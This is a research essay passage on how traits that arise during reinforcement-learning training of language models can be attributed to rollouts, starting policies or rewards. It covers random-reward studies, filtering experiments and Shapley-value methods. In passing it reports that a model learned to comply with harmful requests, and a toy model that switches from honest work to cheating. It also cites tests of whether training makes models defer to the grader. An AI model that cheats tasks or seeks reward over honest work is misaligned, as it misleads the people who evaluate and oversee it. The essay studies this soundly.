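In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025. Since random rewards can't indicate which answers are right, the gains must come from something the model could already do.

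Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping amplifies a model's existing habits, in this case reasoning in code. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 5% once it reaches 6%. A token that starts at 90% never hits the limit, because it would have to reach an impossible 108%. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare tokens. This bias can operate on a fixed batch, so it can have a direct effect. If the bias makes a habit more common in the next batch, feedback can add to that effect.

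Other studies dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a calculation that the clipping bias is too small to matter. On logic puzzles, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often, while random rewards had no significant effect on its code use. Random rewards therefore don't amplify the coding habit in every setting.

Memorisation may explain part of the result. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards shifts the model towards retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the original experiments omitted the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format, so the omission could have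 changed the baseline used to measure the gain.

These experiments mostly compare whole training runs, which mix direct effects with feedback. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, held the data fixed. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from the start of the next phase, which used more selective data. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and both checkpoints then trained on each set with identical random rewards. They did 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of checkpoint and response set.

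| Responses from | Learner | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The learners could not change their data, so every gain in the table is a direct data effect. Large improvements from random rewards therefore do not require a feedback loop. The gains depended on both the source of the responses and the learner, which supports the idea that a starting model matters in both roles. The experiment does not show whether fresh sampling would make the gains larger. A third set of runs, in which each learner generated its own responses from the same starting point, would measure that.

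Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint has some additional capacity to learn, beyond its higher accuracy. Measuring gains in accuracy complicates this conclusion, because random rewards push different runs in different directions, and equal and opposite changes in log-odds don't cancel out in accuracy. Starting at 13.5%, a change of +2 in log-odds gives 54% and a change of −2 gives 2%, for an average gain of 14 points. Starting at 2.5%, the same changes give an average gain of less than 6 points. The later checkpoint could therefore gain more accuracy on average even if the training noise moved both checkpoints equally in log-odds.

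Converting the best results to log-odds makes the learners look more alike on the later checkpoint's responses, where the largest gains were 2.1 for the later learner and 1.8 for the earlier one. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, the gains were 3.2 and 1.4, so the evidence for a real difference between the learners comes mainly from those responses. Each of these figures is a maximum over 16 runs, which is a noisy statistic.

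Mao and colleagues also trained a later OLMo checkpoint on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With random tokens alone, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction evidently elicited habits that training could strengthen. It could have had this effect by changing the model's responses or by changing how the model learned from them, and this comparison does not distinguish the two.

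### Removing a habit's rollouts from every batch

If certain examples caused a trait, retraining without them should reduce it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied this test to OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it previously refused. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to flag the responsible examples. Retraining without these examples significantly reduced the behaviour. The training data did not depend on the model, so the direct and total effects of removal were the same.

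An on-policy run has no fixed list of examples to delete, so researchers have to remove examples by a rule, such as dropping every response that shows the habit. Comparing runs with and without the rule measures the rule's total effect. Nautiyal's retraining was this kind of experiment if the models sampled new responses during retraining.

The effect of filtering out responses that show the habit depends on whether the filter is applied before or after advantages are calculated. In the toy habit model with the average reward as the baseline, responses without the habit supply a share p of the total push towards it, where p is the habit's current rate. Filtering after advantages are calculated therefore removes 99% of the push when the habit's rate is 1%, but only 10% when it is 90%. The habit would still spread from 1% to 50%, but this would take about 52,000 updates instead of 1,080. Filtering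 before advantages are calculated would stop the growth, because the remaining responses all have the same reward and so their advantages are zero.

An imperfect filter may also only delay a trait. In the toy model without a baseline, a filter that catches 90% of the rollouts that show the habit slows its spread to a tenth of the normal speed. The habit would still reach 50% after about 10,800 updates, but the filter would look almost completely effective in an experiment that stopped after 2,000.

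## Crediting the rollouts or the policy that produced them

In the toy habit model with raw rewards, the habit goes from 1% to 50% of responses in about 1,080 updates. Suppose a filter removes every response that shows the habit during 100 of those updates. Filtering the first 100 updates removes about 510 responses and filtering the last 100 removes about 6,900, but the habit ends at 13.5% instead of 50% either way. Each filter sets the run back by 100 updates, so the early and late rollouts were equally necessary.

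### The case for each side

The argument for crediting the rollouts is that a model learns nothing from writing a response unless an update uses it. While the late filter is on, the policy still shows the habit in 13.5% of its responses, but the rate stays there because no update uses those responses. The rate would also stay level if the grader stopped rewarding the habit. An earlier shift in the policy can make a response with the habit likely, but the habit becomes more common only through the gradient from a scored response.

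The case for crediting the earlier shift is that training can only reinforce what the policy produces. In simulations by Soubki and colleagues, a trait can't become more common if none of the available actions shows it. *Echo Chamber* likewise describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours from pretraining. In the filter example, 510 early rollouts also had the same effect as 6,900 late ones, so each early rollout mattered about 13 times as much.

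Both arguments are sound, but each shows only that one cause was necessary, and an outcome can have many necessary causes. Choosing between the two arguments requires either a rule for sharing credit or a more specific question.

### When something else would have done the same job

Deletion tests can mislead when an outcome has more causes than it needs, which philosophers call overdetermination. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, give the example of a function that outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, changing one to 0 doesn't change the output, so testing them one at a time gives neither any credit.

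Rollouts that show the same habit are close to this case. Deleting one of the first such rollouts delays the habit by only a fifth of an update, because the model produces about five more like it in the next batch. After 5,000 updates, the habit's rate is 99.7% with or without that rollout, but removing all such rollouts would have left it at 1%. One could conclude that no single rollout mattered and that the credit belongs to the policy that kept producing them.

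But the early shift is just as replaceable. If a filter blocks it for the first 100 updates, the habit stays at 1% of responses and the same shift happens 100 updates later. After 5,000 updates the rate is again 99.7%. A different starting policy also changes only the timing. The habit takes about 10,100 updates to reach 50% if it starts at 0.1%, and about 250 if it starts at 5%.

Geodesic describes a case where the starting policy seems to matter more early in training than later. Its toy model can attempt tasks honestly, which earns an average reward of 0.8 because some tasks are too hard, or cheat, which earns a reward of 1. Policies that rarely cheat at the start learn the honest solution first. With enough further training they switch to cheating, at least when updates follow the exact gradient. If a reward produces a trait from almost any starting policy, the reward deserves most of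 the credit for the trait's appearance. The rollouts and the early shift can still explain why the trait appeared before training stopped.

When two habits earn the same reward, the response that replaces a deleted one may show the other habit. The reward then explains why the two habits replaced behavior that earned less, but an early lead, or chance in the early batches, largely explains which of them became more common.

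### Why the scores add up to different totals

An investigator might try to settle the matter by scoring every rollout and comparing the totals for the early and late parts of the run. In the toy model, the result depends on the score:

| Measure | Rollouts while the habit rises from 1% to 10% | Rollouts while it rises from 10% to 50% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local scores, in percentage points | 9 | 40 | 49 |
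| Local scores, in log-odds | 2.40 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Replay effects, in log-odds | 1.25 | 1.54 | 2.79 |
| Total effects, in log-odds | 23.7 | 3.3 | 27.0 |

The early rollouts get 18% of the credit in the first row and 88% in the last. Even the two local measures give different results, because a rise from 1% to 10% is small in percentage points but large in log-odds.

The habit's log-odds actually rise by 4.60. Local scores add up to this figure because each one measures how much a rollout changed the log-odds in the update that used it.

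Replay effects add up to less than the full rise in log-odds because later rollouts partly make up for each deletion. A model that missed one example shows the habit slightly less often, so it learns slightly more from each later example. About 28,600 rollouts show the habit during the run, and each gets a replay score of about 0.0001, which leaves 1.81 of the rise unassigned. Deleting all of them together would lower the log-odds by the full 4.60, because no later examples would remain to compensate.

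Total effects add up to more than the actual rise in log-odds because they count the same progress repeatedly. Cancelling any one update sets the run back by one update. Near 50%, the log-odds rise by 0.025 per update, so each of the 1,080 updates gets a score of 0.025, even the first, which directly raised the log-odds by only 0.001. A late rollout gets credit for the rise it causes, and so do the earlier rollouts that made it more likely. The scores sum to 27, but cancelling every update couldn't lower the log-odds by that much, because the model would stay at 1%.

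Dividing every total effect by 5.9 would bring the sum down to 4.60, but the rescaled scores would no longer predict the result of deleting a rollout. Replay effects add up to exactly 4.60 when the baseline is the average reward, but they leave out feedback, so a correct sum isn't enough to validate a measure.

### Dividing credit along the causal chain

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a total among contributors that may duplicate or depend on one another. Each contributor's credit is the change in the total when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the contributors. The credits always add up to the total. In the example with two inputs, each input gets half.

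We can apply the rule to the habit by treating the batches from the first 950 updates as one contributor and the remaining batches as another. Training on the early batches alone raises the habit's rate from 1% to 10%. Training the starting model on only the recorded late batches raises it to 15.7%, and training on both sets raises it to 50%. The early batches add 9 percentage points if they come first and 34.3 if they come second, for an average of about 22. The late batches add 14.7 points if they come first and 40 if they come second, for an average of about 27.

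This average includes a situation that never occurred in the run, in which the starting model trains on late batches. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, object to such combinations when the aim is to pay the suppliers of training data. In their example, a dataset adds five units of performance to a new model, and an identical dataset adds one more unit at the next stage. If the second dataset would also have added five units to the new model, the ordinary Shapley value credits three to each. Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, adds datasets only in the order the developer used them, so it credits five and one. Someone must declare the stages of production, which is easy for a training run because the updates have a known order. For the habit, this method gives 9 points to the early batches and 40 to the late ones, so the early batches get no credit for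 having made the late ones possible.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) also uses causal order, but its rule can give the opposite answer. It explains a model's predictions by dividing credit among the input features. Until a feature is added, the method averages over the values it is likely to have, given the features already present, instead of leaving it out. The user can add root causes first or immediate causes first.

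Suppose we compare against runs in which the habit stayed at about 1%. Whichever batches we consider first, early or late, get all 49 points, because the early batches already imply what the late ones will contain, and the late ones imply that the early shift must have happened.

| Rule | Early batches | Late batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value on recorded batches | 22 | 27 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 9 | 40 |
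| Asymmetric Shapley value, root causes first | 49 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, immediate causes first | 0 | 49 |

The method of Frye and colleagues works with partial knowledge of the causal order, and it drops the requirement that equally informative features get equal credit. In a training run the order is known, but the logs can't be used to decide whether to favour root causes or immediate ones, so the original disagreement remains as a choice of setting in the method. According to the documentation of the software package *shapr* (2025), users of a related method, causal Shapley values, must also specify which groups of features are subject to confounding, where an outside cause makes features vary together.

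Shapley Flow avoids choosing between early and late causes by giving credit to the links between them. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the pavement only through rain, a sprinkler and wetness. Methods that ignore these causal links give the season no credit, while asymmetric Shapley values that favour root causes give it all the credit. Shapley Flow measures what happens when a link fails and the variable at its far end keeps responding to an old, background value. The credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out.

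In the habit example, the early shift affects the final model in two ways. It changes the parameters, so late training starts from a model that already shows the habit in 10% of its responses. It also changes the sampling, because the shifted model generates the late batches. With both effects removed, the final rate is 1.2%. With only the parameter effect, the shifted model trains on batches from an unshifted one and reaches 11.2%. With only the sampling effect, the unshifted model trains on the recorded late batches and reaches 15.7%.

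Averaging over the two orders in which the links can be restored attributes about 22 points to the parameter link and 27 to the sampling link. The early shift is credited with all 49 points through its outgoing links, and 27 of those points pass through the late batches. Crediting both the early shift and the late batches with the 27 points doesn't count them twice, because they belong to a single path that runs through both.

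These two credits are versions of the direct and feedback effects. The shift's direct effect is 34 points when measured on the original run's batches and 10 on the unshifted model's batches. Shapley Flow averages these figures, which splits the interaction equally between the two routes. With an unclipped importance ratio for whole responses, though, the sampling link would get no credit.

Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph and a background run for comparison. It also needs many combinations of models and batches, most of which never occurred in training. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orderings to explain survival predictions based on 18 measurements per person. Evaluating a model's prediction takes little computation, but here each ordering would require several partial training runs. The method therefore seems practical for a few large blocks of training, but not for individual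 rollouts.

### Matching the measure to the question

Rege argues that many attribution methods give different results because they answer different questions. To specify a question fully, one has to choose what to alter (such as deleting a single rollout or a prompt), what happens to the later data (such as replaying or re-running the later batches), and which final quantity to measure (such as the habit or the reward).

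**Filtering a recorded dataset.** A developer who will train again on stored batches needs the direct effect, since the other batches won't change. The total effect can recommend the wrong deletions for this purpose. Suppose the developer can remove only 512 of the rollouts that show the habit:

| Rollouts removed | Final rate after training on recorded batches | Final rate with fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|
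| First 512 that show the habit | 48.7% | 13.5% |
| Last 512 that show the habit | 48.7% | 48.7% |

On recorded data, the developer's choice of which rollouts to remove makes no difference. A ranking by total effect would strongly favour removing the first 512, but the improvement it predicts could only come from fresh sampling. For larger deletions, the developer should test removing the whole group, because the individual scores don't add up to the group's effect.

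For an intervention in a live run, where the model will go on generating its own data, the total effect is the relevant measure. Hu and colleagues use local scores to remove harmful records from each batch of a live run before the model generates the next. In tests by Liu and colleagues on six control and navigation tasks, this method needed 53% to 86% as much data as standard training. Its success can be measured as a total effect, even though the local scores leave out feedback.

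Local scores may work less well against a rare habit. In the toy model, a rollout at the start scores only about twice as high as one at the end, but its total effect is 50 times as large. Liu and colleagues found that local scores also tend to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode.

Replay can even get the sign of an experience's effect wrong. Rege proves that in a two-round choice problem, the average replay effect can be negative while the total effect is positive. Rege's explanation is that a bad result can look harmful on the recorded data but help the learner by steering its next choice towards the better option.

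Rege also proves that the gap between the average replay effect and the total effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no choice is close to certain or impossible. This supports using replay over a short, fixed window. It gives less support for using replay on a run that continues until a habit becomes common, because halving the step size in the toy model doubles the number of updates needed. The total effect of an early nudge is therefore still 50 times its direct effect when the habit reaches 50%.

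Deleting rollouts from one run can't show whether the trait would have arisen anyway, because similar rollouts may take their place. An experimenter has to vary the conditions that produce the rollouts. Repeating the run with new random seeds shows how much the trait depends on chance. If it appears in all of 20 runs with different seeds, one can be 95% confident that it would appear in at least 86% of such runs. Experimenters can also start from different checkpoints to test the role of the initial policy, or change the reward to test the pressure that training applies.

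*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026, LessWrong) applied the test that Højmark and colleagues had used on o3 to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The increase in deference to the grader seen in o3 did not appear. This is evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't produce the trait from every starting policy. But the two models differ in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Researchers could isolate the effect of the starting policy by training two Olmo checkpoints with the same prompts and rewards. Training one checkpoint with two reward rules would isolate the effect of the reward.
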